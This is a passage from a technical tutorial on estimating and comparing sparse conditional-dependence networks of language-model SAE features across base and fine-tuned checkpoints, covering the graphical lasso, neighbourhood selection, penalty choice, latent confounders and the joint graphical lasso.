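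Suppose a hidden feature has k children, each equal to the hidden feature plus independent noise, where the hidden feature and each noise term have variance 1. The children have no direct links to each other, so K_O is the identity matrix. Each entry of K_OH is −1 and K_H is k + 1, so the second term subtracts 1/(k + 1) from every entry of K_O. With four children, the diagonal entries become 0.8 and the others −0.2, which gives all six pairs of children a partial correlation of 0.25. In general, the false partial correlation is 1/k. Two children get a single edge of 0.5, which looks like a strong direct link, while 100 children get 4,950 edges of only 0.01.

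This difference between concentrated and spread-out effects decides whether the trace can be removed. Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2010), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, estimate the two terms as separate matrices, a sparse S for the direct network and a low-rank L for the hidden variables. They choose the pair that minimises

−log-likelihood(S − L) + λ(γ‖S‖₁ + trace L),

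where ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of S. The first penalty pushes entries of S to zero, and the second pushes the eigenvalues of L to zero, which keeps its rank low. S − L must be positive definite, and L may have no negative eigenvalues. The problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a merely local optimum.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that the split is reliable only if no node has too many direct edges and each hidden variable affects many nodes. Otherwise, a dense cluster of direct edges can be mistaken for the effect of a hidden variable, or a hidden variable that affects only two nodes can be mistaken for a direct edge between them. For r hidden variables whose effects are spread evenly over p nodes, their measure of how concentrated those effects are can be as small as about √(r/p), so direct and hidden effects are easier to separate in bigger networks.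 However, the effect of an omitted SAE feature may well be concentrated. If the dictionary has divided one concept into several narrow features, an omitted one may affect only two or three of the chosen nodes. Even a correct L doesn't identify the hidden features, because infinitely many sets of hidden variables produce the same matrix.

The extra low-rank term doesn't always help in practice either. *Discussion* (2012), a published response to the method, describes a small simulation with as many samples as variables. The data contained hidden variables, but including the low-rank term did not seem to improve on an ordinary sparse estimate. That setting is much harder than a network of 300 features measured on many thousands of tokens, so the result is weak evidence about performance here.

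A simpler remedy is to fit the graphical lasso with a small penalty and then delete every entry below a cut-off. Wang and Allen (2021), in *Thresholded Graphical Lasso Adjusts for Latent Variables*, show that raising the penalty instead shrinks real edges along with false ones and can introduce some false ones. In their main simulations, with 30 observed and 20 hidden nodes, thresholding recovered the true edges better than the sparse-plus-low-rank method in nearly all settings. These comparisons gave each method the true number of edges, but thresholding also did better when the number was estimated from the data.

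They also analysed recordings of 227 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex over 115,735 time points, while the animal watched gratings drift in one of eight directions. Nobody knows the true wiring, so they measured the share of edges that joined two neurons preferring the same direction. The share was 18 per cent for the graphical lasso, 29 per cent for the sparse-plus-low-rank method and 32 per cent for thresholding. It is unclear whether the higher shares reflect more direct connections, because neurons that prefer the same direction also respond to the same gratings, and the grating is a common cause that the network leaves out. A method that drew edges between neurons merely because they shared input would also score well. The thresholded graph was also the sparsest, so part of the gain may come from keeping only strong edges.

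Wang and Allen's guarantee is also poorly suited to datasets as large as those language models produce. It holds only if the hidden variables change each covariance by at most a constant times √(log p / n), where p is the number of nodes and n is the number of independent samples. With 300 nodes and 100,000 samples, the square root is about 0.008, and it shrinks as n grows. The hidden feature in the example above adds 1 to every covariance, however many tokens one collects.

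Yin and colleagues are more optimistic about omissions. They argue that a penalty filters out weak dependencies whatever their source, so the resulting graph is conservative. The 1/k rule supports this for causes with many children but not for those with few. They have some evidence from a benchmark of 16 small transformers with known circuits, where their penalised regressions produced 0.44 false edges per case, compared with 0.54 for a leading method based on interventions. However, those regressions used a known layer order and worked on the model's own components, whereas a network of features chosen from one layer has no such order and omits most of the dictionary.

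Omitted variables are easier to recover in language models than in brains, because computing a missing feature takes only another pass through the encoder, whereas a neuroscientist can't go back and record missing neurons. If an edge looks suspicious, adding likely common causes as nodes is better than relying on a correction for causes one could have measured.

### A few enormous activations

Some coordinates of the residual stream take values thousands of times larger than their neighbours. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same 5,000 texts through 27 checkpoints. In Gemma 3 4B IT, the largest activation was 245,760, while the median size in that token's vector was 86.5. Under an existing definition that they applied, an activation is "massive" if its size is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the token's median.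 Of the 24 checkpoints in the main comparison, 20 had at least one massive activation. Peaks varied by model family, from 122 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B IT.

These values occur regularly in the models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, from which the residual stream carries them forward, and finds that the affected tokens have nearly the same properties whatever the input. The values typically occur in a fixed coordinate on the start token, the marker placed before every text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports an attempt to make them unnecessary by giving small models a separate, protected channel for their answer, but the models developed the same outlier inside that channel.

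A covariance averages products, so a few tokens with very large activations can outweigh all the rest. Suppose two coordinates are independent with variance 1 on ordinary tokens, but on one token in a thousand they take the values 1,000 and 500. Their covariance is then about 500 and their correlation 0.998. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation doesn't help, because the correlation already includes that division. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports the same effect across whole layers. In models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two directions account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance, while in models without them it takes hundreds of directions.

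The peaks can also change between checkpoints. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the peak stayed the same at 1.5 billion parameters, rose by half a per cent at 7 billion, and fell from 30,848 to 22,144 at 32 billion. If the value of 1,000 in the example fell by the same proportion as at 32 billion, the covariance would drop by 28 per cent even if nothing changed on ordinary tokens.

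The first precaution is to leave out the start token and any padding, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) did when extracting activations from Gemma 2 2B. This may not remove every extreme value, so the covariance estimate should also limit the influence of those that remain, for example by clipping each variable. Capping both coordinates in the example at 5 lowers their correlation from 0.998 to 0.02. The caps should be the same at both checkpoints, since different caps would themselves create differences.

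Another way is to replace each value by its rank and correlate the ranks. The extreme tokens then count only as the highest-ranked ones, and the correlation in the example is about 0.003. If the data are jointly Gaussian apart from a monotone distortion of each variable, the formula 2 sin(πr/6) converts a rank correlation r into the ordinary correlation between the undistorted variables. Estimating the correlation matrix pair by pair in this way can produce negative eigenvalues, which need correcting before the fit. Ranks also work badly for features that are zero on most tokens, because all the zeros tie, and such features need their own models.

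Clipping and ranking do not solve the problem of features that determine one another. Either can make a singular matrix invertible, as the encoder's threshold does, even though one feature still determines another. Both also discard information. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* interprets its result as evidence that the outliers serve a function, and if fine-tuning works partly through them, a network estimated from clipped data will miss that part of its effect. It therefore makes sense to report the size and position of the outliers separately at each checkpoint.

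### Checks to run before fitting

The following checks need only the correlation matrix and some regressions. They should use the same clipping as the final analysis. They should also be run separately on each checkpoint, because a correlation matrix that is nearly singular at only one checkpoint can produce what looks like a large differential network.

**Rank.** Count the eigenvalues that are larger than rounding error. If there are fewer than there are nodes, some nodes are exact combinations of others, and the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero show which. For the covariance matrix of x₁, x₂ and their sum, that eigenvector is proportional to (1, 1, −1). Too few samples also lower the rank. Yin and colleagues' data had 32,768 features per layer but 8,551 prompts, so a covariance matrix for one layer would have a rank of at most 8,550 whatever the features were. (They regressed each layer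 on the one before with a penalty, which doesn't require inverting it.)

The **condition number** of a matrix is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, and it limits how much a small relative error in the matrix can grow when the matrix is inverted. If the third feature is x₁ + x₂ plus noise of variance 0.01, the condition number of the correlation matrix is about 800. If fine-tuning then raises the noise variance to 0.02, no correlation changes by more than 0.002, but every off-diagonal precision entry halves, from 100 to 50 in absolute value. With enough data, a test of precision entries would report three changed edges. There is no universal cut-off, but a condition number in the hundreds is a reason to look for near-duplicates.

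**Variance explained by the other nodes.** Regressing each node on all the others gives the share of its variance that they explain, which equals 1 − 1/(Σ_ii Ω_ii). For feature B in the chain at the base checkpoint, this share is 0.53, which leaves nearly half the variance to analyse. For the noisy sum above, it is 0.995, so that node's edges describe only the last half per cent of its variance. Nodes like this are better merged with their near-duplicates or dropped. However, linear regression misses other kinds of determinism. In the example with three thresholds, the first two features explain only 62 per cent of the third's variance linearly, although either one determines it completely. Repeating the regressions with a flexible method, such as decision trees, and scoring them on held-out prompts will expose many such cases.

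**Adding and dropping nodes.** The analyst should refit the network with a provisional penalty after removing each suspicious node in turn, then after adding the omitted features most correlated with the chosen ones. With a penalty of 0.1, x₁ and x₂ have a partial correlation of −0.40 when their sum is in the network and 0 when it isn't. Adding x₁ − x₂ as a fourth node also brings the partial correlation to 0. In the hidden-cause example, adding the missing parent removes all six edges among its four children. Some change is normal, since each edge is conditional on all the other nodes in the network. If the edges of interest appear and disappear with reasonable changes to the nodes, the analyst should compare groups of related features instead of single ones.

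## Estimating the network of one checkpoint

Once the chosen features have passed these checks, their activations form a table with one row per token and one column per feature, with each column scaled to variance 1. The network is estimated from the inverse of the sample covariance matrix, using a rule that sets small entries to exactly zero. Without such a rule, sampling noise would leave every entry nonzero, and the graph would join every pair of features.

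### The graphical lasso

The graphical lasso chooses the positive definite matrix Ω that maximises

log det Ω − tr(SΩ) − λ Σ_{i≠j} |Ω_ij|,

where S is the sample covariance matrix and λ is the penalty. The first two terms are the Gaussian log-likelihood, up to constants. The trace, tr(SΩ), is the average over tokens of xᵀΩx, the quantity in the exponent of the Gaussian density, so it is large when Ω makes the observed activations improbable. Shrinking Ω towards zero would make the trace vanish, but log det Ω then falls without limit. The best balance between these two terms is at Ω = S⁻¹.

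The last term charges λ for each unit of off-diagonal entry. It produces exact zeros because an absolute value has the same slope everywhere, so the saving from removing the last 0.01 of an entry is as large as from removing the first. (Some versions also charge for the diagonal, including the one used for the table of x₁, x₂ and their sum.)

Let W be the fitted covariance matrix, the inverse of the fitted Ω. W equals S on the diagonal, differs from it by exactly λ wherever the graph has an edge, and differs by at most λ elsewhere. We can use these conditions to solve small cases by hand, including a chain of three features, where the result is surprising.

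With unlimited data, S holds the true correlations, which at the base checkpoint are 0.6 for A–B and B–C and 0.36 for A–C. If λ is 0.1 and the fitted graph had only the two correct edges, their fitted correlations would be 0.5 each, and the fitted A–C correlation would be their product, 0.25. This differs from 0.36 by 0.11, which is more than λ, so the solution includes a false edge between A and C, with a partial correlation of 0.013. At the tuned checkpoint, the same calculation gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 against a true value of 0.18. The difference is 0.08, which is less than λ, so the graph is correct. An analyst comparing which edges are present would wrongly report that fine-tuning had removed the A–C edge.

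A penalty of 0.2 removes the false edge, but it also shrinks the A–B partial correlation at the base checkpoint from 0.51 to 0.37. Deleting very small edges after the fit, as Wang and Allen do, is a gentler fix in this case.

Computation is fast enough to be practical at this scale. *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2007) presents a fast algorithm for the method that cycles through the nodes. For each node, it fits a lasso, which is a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, and then updates the matching row and column of W. The program solved problems with 1,000 nodes in about a minute on computers of the time.

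### One regression per node

A simpler method skips the matrix. In a regression of feature a on all the others, the coefficient on feature b is −Ω_ab/Ω_aa, so the features with non-zero coefficients are exactly a's neighbours in the graph. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-Dimensional Graphs and Variable Selection with the Lasso*, therefore run one lasso per node, minimising

(1/n) ‖x_a − Σ_b θ_b x_b‖² + λ Σ_b |θ_b|,

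and take the features with non-zero θ_b as the estimated neighbours of a. This is called neighbourhood selection. Each pair of features appears in two regressions, which can disagree. The AND rule keeps an edge only if both regressions select it, and the OR rule keeps it if either does.

In one simulation, Meinshausen and Bühlmann drew 600 observations from a network with 1,000 nodes and 1,747 edges. Each rule found 1,109 of the true edges and only two false ones, though 202 of the 1,109 differed between the rules. In the chain of three features, neighbourhood selection avoids the false edge because regressing A on B and C gives C a coefficient of zero at any penalty.

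The regressions in neighbourhood selection don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel, and each can use a short list of candidate neighbours instead of the whole dictionary. The graphical lasso needs the full matrix, which for a dictionary of 131,072 features has 8.6 billion distinct pairs and takes about 69 gigabytes to store in single precision. The difference in speed hardly matters for a few hundred nodes. In Friedman and colleagues' timings on 100 to 400 nodes, the graphical lasso took about three times as long as neighbourhood selection, but never more than 2.5 seconds.

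However, neighbourhood selection produces two estimates of each relation and no single precision matrix. When comparing checkpoints, it is therefore better suited to finding which edges exist than to measuring how strong they are.

### When the estimate can be trusted

*High-dimensional covariance estimation by minimizing ℓ1-penalized log-determinant divergence* (Ravikumar, Wainwright and colleagues, 2008) proves that the graphical lasso finds the right edges with high probability if the sample is large enough, the weakest edge is strong enough and the network satisfies a condition called incoherence.

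The required sample size grows as d² log p, where p is the number of nodes and d is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row of Ω (a node's edges plus one for the diagonal). Going from 300 nodes to 131,072 roughly doubles the requirement, while raising d from 5 to 50 multiplies it by 100. A single node with many edges can therefore increase the required sample size more than thousands of extra nodes. For neighbourhood selection, the requirement grows as d log p, and Ravikumar and colleagues suspect that the d² in their result comes from the proof, not the method.

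These rates describe how the required sample size grows, but they don't give a usable sample size. Even with the most favourable value of every constant in the theorem, it would take more than 100 million independent samples to guarantee that a 300-node network with no edges is estimated to have none. The constants get worse for rare features. For a binary feature that is on for 0.44 per cent of tokens, one factor in the bound is nearly 300 times larger than for a Gaussian variable. For variables with heavier tails, the required sample size grows as a power of p instead of its logarithm.

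The smallest non-zero entry of Ω must also exceed a constant times √(log p / n). With 300 nodes and 100,000 independent samples, the square root is 0.0075. If fine-tuning weakens an edge below this threshold, the edge will appear to have been removed.

Incoherence requires that the edges not predict the non-edges too well. Suppose we multiply the activations of each pair of features together on every token, then regress the product for a pair without an edge on the products for all pairs with edges and the squared activations of the individual features. The absolute values of the coefficients must add up to less than 1 for every pair without an edge.

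For A and C in the chain, the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.56 at the base checkpoint, which is why the false edge appeared. At the tuned checkpoint the sum is 1.08, which also fails the condition, but the graphical lasso still gets that graph right. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Ravikumar and colleagues work out the same condition for a hub with three neighbours, where it fails once each correlation with the hub exceeds 0.414. The equivalent condition for neighbourhood selection holds there for any correlation below 1, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that it holds for every graph without cycles. This difference matters because correlations of 0.5 or 0.6 are not extreme.

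### Features driven by a few common factors

Heinävaara, Leppä-aho and colleagues (2016), in *On the inconsistency of ℓ1-penalised sparse precision matrix estimation*, studied a structure on which these methods fail badly. They simulated two inputs and ten outputs, all observed, with each output a weighted sum of the inputs plus a little noise. The outputs are independent of each other once the inputs are known, so the true graph has no edges between them. Yet when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or less, the graphical lasso did little better than random guessing, even though it was tuned to return the correct number of edges. The result was similar with 100 and 1,000 samples.

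The penalty causes the failure. For example, if an input has variance 1 and an output equals that input plus noise of variance 0.01, the precision entry between them is −100. With λ at 0.1, the penalty on that entry and its mirror image lowers the objective by 20, while including the edge improves the log-likelihood terms by only about 4.6. An empty graph therefore scores better than the true one, and collecting more data doesn't help. As the noise variance shrinks, the penalty grows in proportion to its inverse, while the log-likelihood gain grows only with the logarithm of that inverse.

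They also gave the graphical lasso the exact covariance matrix, which amounts to unlimited data. It recovered the network perfectly whenever the incoherence sum was below 1, but recovery got worse quickly above that. Inverting the sample covariance matrix and deleting small entries from the inverse worked much better at low and moderate noise.

To see how often real data meet the condition, they drew random subsets of genes from breast cancer samples, thresholded each subset's precision matrix and treated the result as a true network. With 20 or more genes, the condition essentially never held. About 40 per cent of the matrix entries were non-zero, so these networks may be a harder test than a typical sparse graph.

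SAE features probably resemble the simulation closely enough to be a concern, because near-duplicate features have little independent noise. Neighbourhood selection can also do poorly on such data. Its proof excludes nearly singular covariance matrices, and a related column-by-column method in the comparison did better than the graphical lasso but was still poor when noise was low.

An analyst can repeat the gene experiment on their own data by treating the fitted network as the truth, simulating Gaussian data from it with the same number of samples, refitting, and counting the errors. If the method can't recover the network used in the simulation, there is little reason to trust the original fit. With a few hundred nodes and many thousands of tokens, the analyst can also compute the plain inverse and delete its small entries, which gives a useful comparison.

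### Setting the penalty

Everything so far depends on the penalty λ. In machine learning, the usual way to choose it is cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and keeps the penalty that best predicts the rest. This is a poor way to find edges. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove it with an example in which only two of many variables are related. As the number of variables and samples grows, the penalty that predicts best gives a node in that pair the wrong neighbours with probability approaching 1. A penalty large enough to exclude all the noise variables also shrinks the one real coefficient, which hurts prediction, so the penalty that predicts best is smaller and lets in some noise variables.

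Friedman and colleagues ran into the problem with measurements of 11 proteins in 7,466 cells, where cross-validation selected no penalty at all, leaving an edge between every pair of proteins. They also found that scoring the held-out data by likelihood gave much steadier results than scoring it by prediction error. A common correction is the one-standard-error rule, which takes the largest penalty whose error is within one standard error of the minimum. In the simulations in *Guidelines for LASSO and derivatives use under different dependence and scale structures* (2025), the penalty with the minimum error let in several noise variables, while the one-standard-error rule largely avoided them. When the predictors were strongly correlated, however, the rule also left out some of the real ones.

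The extended Bayesian information criterion (extended BIC) charges for edges directly. Each candidate graph gets the score

−2 × log-likelihood + E log n + 4γE log p,

where E is its number of edges and γ, usually between 0 and 1, sets the extra charge for having many nodes to choose from. The lowest score wins. Setting γ to 0 gives the ordinary BIC. Adding an edge with partial correlation r improves the first term by about nr², so each criterion implies a cut-off for r. The table shows the cut-offs for 300 nodes and 100,000 independent samples, together with the number of false edges to expect if none of the 44,850 pairs were truly linked. A charge of 2 per edge is roughly what cross-validation amounts to in large samples.

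| Criterion | Charge per edge | Smallest partial correlation kept | Expected false edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation (approximate) | 2 | 0.004 | 7,050 |
| BIC | 11.5 | 0.011 | 31 |
| Extended BIC, γ = 0.5 | 22.9 | 0.015 | 0.08 |

There are too many possible graphs to try them all, so analysts score only the ones that the graphical lasso produces as λ varies. *Extended Bayesian Information Criteria for Gaussian Graphical Models* (2010) reports that this combination works well in simulations, even where the assumptions of the supporting theory don't hold. But tokens from the same text are not independent, so the effective n is smaller than the token count and the cut-offs in the table are too low for real activations.

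Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, introduced, replaces the search for one good penalty with repeated fits. The analyst draws random halves of the data, typically 100 times, estimates a graph from each, and keeps the edges that appear in at least a share π of them. If each fit selects q edges on average out of N candidate pairs, the expected number of false edges is at most

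q² / ((2π − 1)N).

With 44,850 pairs and π = 0.9, a penalty that gives about 189 edges per fit limits the expected number of false edges to 1.

The bound assumes that the method beats random guessing and that every false edge is equally likely to be selected. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) calls these assumptions unachievable in practice but reports that the bound was quite reliable in experiments with the lasso. A refinement described in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) drops both assumptions but bounds a slightly different quantity, the number of selected edges that a single fit would rarely pick.

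Resampling removes only errors that vary from sample to sample, so a stable edge can still be false. With a small penalty and enough data, the false A–C edge in the chain would appear in nearly every half-sample, and so would an edge created by an omitted common cause. For a network of a few hundred features, the extended BIC is a reasonable way to set the penalty, and stability selection can then show which edges depend on the particular tokens drawn.

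### Networks of language model features

In early 2026, a researcher applied neighbourhood selection to an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on layer 10 of Google's Gemma 2 27B. The text came from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. For each feature, the procedure picked the features most strongly correlated with it and ran a lasso on them. It then applied the AND rule. The researcher repeated this on 30 random samples, with 200 activation samples per feature. Each repeat included a control that shuffled every feature's values separately, which destroys all dependence between features.

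| Resamples containing the edge | Edges found | Edges expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| At least 20 | 1,389 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

A single fit is very weak evidence for any particular edge, because about 96 per cent of the edges seen at least once could be due to chance. Among edges seen at least twice, that share falls to 3.5 per cent. The 302 edges that appeared in every fit connected 227 features. Some of these features formed small groups with a clear grammatical theme, such as possessive pronouns or forms of "to be", and many of the smallest groups consisted of near-duplicate features.

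Shuffling removes indirect relations as well as direct ones, so an edge can pass the shuffled control simply because two features share a cause. Choosing candidates by correlation also misses pairs that are linked only conditionally, such as two uncorrelated features with a common effect. If chance edges had fallen at random over all 8.6 billion pairs, only about two would have appeared in more than one resample, but the expected number was 1,981. Some pairs are evidently much more prone to false edges than others, contrary to the assumption behind the original stability selection bound.

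*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, an ICML 2026 paper, uses a similar combination of screening, neighbourhood selection and comparison with a null. It studies SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope collection, using text from FineWeb and from WMDP-bio, which concerns hazardous biology. The graphs were sparse and stable under resampling, and many neighbourhoods linked features with related meanings. Neither similarity between decoder directions nor raw correlation explained them well. Some structure appeared in both sets of text and some in only one, which supports estimating a separate network for each type of prompt.

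In CircuitLasso, Yin and colleagues use the lasso to regress each component only on earlier ones, so every edge has a direction. This also avoids false edges between two causes of a common effect, because they never use later components as predictors. But the result isn't a conditional dependence graph in the sense used here, since an edge doesn't account for all the other variables.

The error counts on InterpBench, the benchmark of small transformers with known circuits, include missed edges as well as false ones. Over 17 tasks, CircuitLasso made 3.16 errors on average. The two competing methods, which use gradients to approximate the effect of intervening on each edge, made 2.98 and 3.61. CircuitLasso took 16.3 seconds per task, while the other two took 49.1 and 33.7 seconds, respectively.

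CircuitLasso is clearly faster, but its accuracy is less impressive than the comparison suggests. The true circuits in the 16 synthetic tasks have only two to eight edges. A graph with no edges would have 3.3 errors on average, and CircuitLasso's graphs had 2.4. CircuitLasso found about 40 per cent of the true edges, and in four tasks it found none. The competitor with the fewest errors found 49 per cent.

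Yin and colleagues also applied the method to SAE features of GPT-2 small on sentences from a grammar test. One link joined a feature for words ending in "-self" to a feature for hunger and thirst. They call the link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur together in the data, which includes sentences such as "He said that himself was hungry." They also used the features to predict whether a sentence was grammatical, and chose the penalty by accuracy on held-out sentences, a criterion that tends to admit noise variables. The chosen model was right on 95.7 per cent of the training sentences but only 72.8 per cent of the held-out ones. With the heaviest penalty, which left almost nothing in the model, accuracy on the held-out sentences was still 69.1 per cent.

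All of these studies fit linear regressions, which are poorly suited to features that are zero on most tokens. Ising models avoid this mismatch by treating each feature as on or off. None of the studies compares two checkpoints.

### Why subtracting two graphs mostly reports noise

Comparing checkpoints by estimating a graph for each and listing the edges that appear in only one can be very misleading, as the resampling table shows. Any two of the 30 resamples share the same model, SAE and text source, so every difference between their graphs is noise. If one resample were labeled as the base checkpoint and the other as the tuned one, those differences would look like effects of fine-tuning.

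If an edge appears in k of the 30 resamples, a randomly chosen resample contains it with probability k/30, and two randomly chosen resamples both contain it with probability k(k − 1)/870. The table omits some values of k, so its counts give only ranges. On average, a graph had between 12,200 and 15,600 edges, and two graphs shared only 13 to 26 per cent of them. Subtracting one graph from another would therefore show at least 20,800 changed edges on average, more than either graph contains.

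Two hundred activation samples per feature is a small number, and more data would reduce the noise. But controlling false edges well isn't enough, because an edge missed in only one graph also counts as a change. In Meinshausen and Bühlmann's simulation with 1,000 nodes, only two edges were false, but the method found just 63 per cent of the 1,747 true edges. If someone estimated the same network again from fresh data, and each true edge had the same 63 per cent chance of being found, about 810 true edges would appear in one graph and not the other.

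Keeping only the most stable edges doesn't help much either. An edge that a single fit finds 97 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of appearing in all 30 resamples. If an analyst required edges to appear in all 30 at both checkpoints, such an edge would seem to have changed almost half the time. Running both checkpoints on the same tokens cancels some of the errors, but because the fits are separate, a weak edge can still land just above the cut-off in one and just below it in the other.

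## Estimating both networks together with the joint graphical lasso

Fitting the networks separately produces false differences because neither fit uses information from the other. Danaher, Wang and Witten (2011), in *The joint graphical lasso for inverse covariance estimation across multiple classes*, estimate the networks in one optimisation that penalises dissimilarity. With a suitable penalty, two corresponding entries differ only if the difference improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds.

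### The objective and its two penalties

The joint graphical lasso chooses positive definite matrices Ω¹ and Ω² that maximise

Σ_k n_k [log det Ωᵏ − tr(SᵏΩᵏ)] − P(Ω¹, Ω²),

where Sᵏ is the sample covariance matrix of checkpoint k and n_k its number of tokens. The sum is the Gaussian log-likelihood of both checkpoints, up to constants. If both process the same text, n₁ and n₂ are equal and we can divide everything by n. All penalties below are on that scale.

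P has two parts. The first is λ₁ times the sum of the absolute off-diagonal entries of both matrices, which makes each network sparse. On its own it would give two separate graphical lassos. The second part links the checkpoints, and Danaher and colleagues offer two versions of it:

- Fused: λ₂ Σ_ij |Ω¹_ij − Ω²_ij|
- Group: λ₂ Σ_{i≠j} √((Ω¹_ij)² + (Ω²_ij)²)

The fused penalty pulls corresponding entries towards the same value, and it produces exact ties for the same reason that the ordinary penalty produces exact zeros. The group penalty only encourages zeros in the same places. It is the same for entries of 0.5 and 0.5 as for 0.5 and −0.5, even though the sign flips in the second pair.

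The fused penalty is better for finding changed edges. Its output separates pairs that differ between checkpoints from pairs that don't, which matches the definition of a differential network by value. Under the group penalty, nearly every nonzero entry differs slightly between checkpoints, so the analyst has to add a cut-off (Danaher and colleagues used 0.01 in their simulations). The group penalty isn't well suited to finding changes in presence either, because it always gives both checkpoints the same edges when λ₁ is zero.

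Both penalties treat every pair of nodes separately. *Node-Based Learning of Multiple Gaussian Graphical Models* (2013) proposes a penalty for cases where the differences between networks come from a few nodes whose connections change together. This penalty could suit a model in which fine-tuning changed how one refusal feature relates to many others.

### The alternating algorithm

The likelihood and the penalty are each easy to handle separately. Danaher and colleagues therefore use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps two copies of each precision matrix. One copy, Ω, is updated using the likelihood, and the other, Z, using the penalty. A third matrix, U, accumulates the difference between them. Each iteration has three steps.

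1. **Likelihood step.** For each checkpoint, compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of S − ρ(Z − U), where ρ is a positive constant that the analyst sets. Keep the eigenvectors and replace each eigenvalue d with (−d + √(d² + 4ρ)) / 2ρ. The result is the new Ω.
2. **Penalty step.** Add U to the new Ω at each checkpoint, then find the Z that best trades closeness to this sum against the penalty. This splits into a small separate problem for each pair of nodes.
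3. **Dual update.** Add Ω − Z to U, so that any remaining disagreement counts for more in the next iteration.

The new eigenvalues in the first step are always positive, so the algorithm, like the ordinary graphical lasso, returns an answer even when S is singular. With ρ = 1, for example, an eigenvalue of 0 becomes 1 and an eigenvalue of −1 becomes 1.62. The copies agree at convergence, but after a finite number of iterations only Z has exact zeros and ties, so an analyst should read the edges from Z.

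With two checkpoints and the fused penalty, the second step is simple. If corresponding entries in the two matrices differ by more than 2λ₂/ρ, the step moves each towards the other by λ₂/ρ. Otherwise, it replaces both with their average. It then moves every off-diagonal entry towards zero by λ₁/ρ, stopping at zero.

If λ₂/ρ = 0.1 and λ₁/ρ = 0.05, entries of 0.50 and 0.10 first become 0.40 and 0.20, because their difference of 0.40 is more than 0.2. They then become 0.35 and 0.15, which is half the original difference. Entries of 0.50 and 0.35 differ by only 0.15, so both become 0.425, then 0.375. If this were the last iteration, the analyst would report the second edge as unchanged.

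### How small a change can survive

The cut-off of 0.2 in that example isn't the smallest change the method can detect, because it depends on ρ, which affects the speed of the algorithm but not its final answer. The chain of three features shows what happens at convergence. Safety fine-tuning lowers the B–C correlation from 0.6 to 0.3 and leaves the A–B link alone. Suppose there is unlimited data, λ₁ is 0.1, and the fused penalty applies only to off-diagonal entries. (Danaher and colleagues also include the diagonal.) The exact solutions are:

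| λ₂ | B–C precision entry, base → tuned | Size of the change | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.66 → −0.21 | 0.45 | All three |
| 0.05 | −0.56 → −0.27 | 0.30 | B–C |
| 0.10 | −0.48 → −0.33 | 0.15 | B–C |
| 0.15 | −0.40 → −0.40 | 0 | None |
| True values | −0.94 → −0.33 | 0.61 | B–C |

In the first row, where the fits are separate, the graphical lasso adds the false A–C edge at the base checkpoint, which also shifts the A–B entry slightly. Any λ₂ from 0.02 to 0.15 removes both errors and leaves the one real change. This is the main benefit of fitting the networks together.

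The drawback is that the real change looks smaller than it is, and it disappears at λ₂ = 0.15, which is half the drop in the B–C correlation. In this chain, a drop from 0.60 to 0.55 would show up only if λ₂ were below 0.025, and more data wouldn't help if the penalty stayed the same. An unchanged edge therefore means that any change was too small to show up at the chosen λ₂, not that fine-tuning had no effect.

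Fine-tuning may well produce many such small changes, but language models supply enough data to use a much smaller penalty than biologists can. The sampling error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n, or 0.08 for 150 patients and 0.003 for 100,000 independent tokens. A λ₂ of 0.01 would be far too small for the patient data but reasonable for the tokens.

The size of a change also needs a separate estimate, because the penalty biases the estimates, as *Statistical inference using debiased group graphical lasso for multiple sparse precision matrices* (2025) notes. Danaher and colleagues suggest running the method again with smaller penalties on the selected edges. *Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection for multi-condition network inference* refits each network separately with no penalty on its selected edges. Refitting separately reduces the shrinkage, but entries that were equal across the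 networks can then differ, so the analyst should record which entries were equal before refitting.

### Splitting the problem into blocks

Computing the eigenvalues of a p × p matrix takes time proportional to p³. Danaher and colleagues avoid much of this by checking in advance whether the solution falls into separate blocks of nodes. With two checkpoints and the fused penalty, two groups of nodes have no edges between them in either network exactly when every pair i, j across the groups satisfies

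|S¹_ij| ≤ λ₁ + λ₂, |S²_ij| ≤ λ₁ + λ₂ and |S¹_ij + S²_ij| ≤ 2λ₁.

Two nodes are linked if their pair violates at least one of these conditions, and each block consists of all the nodes connected to one another through any series of links. Solving each block separately gives exactly the same answer as solving the whole problem.

Danaher and colleagues used this rule on gene activity in airway cells from 97 patients with lung cancer and 90 controls. Fitting all 17,772 genes took less than two minutes. They had scaled each gene to variance 1 within each group, which makes the covariances correlations, and set λ₁ to 0.95 and λ₂ to 0.005. With these settings, a pair of genes violates the rule only if its correlation in either group exceeds 0.955 in absolute value or the average of the two correlations exceeds 0.95 in absolute value. Only 278 genes had any connection. Even if those had formed a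 single block, each eigenvalue computation would have taken about 1/260,000 as much work as one on all the genes.

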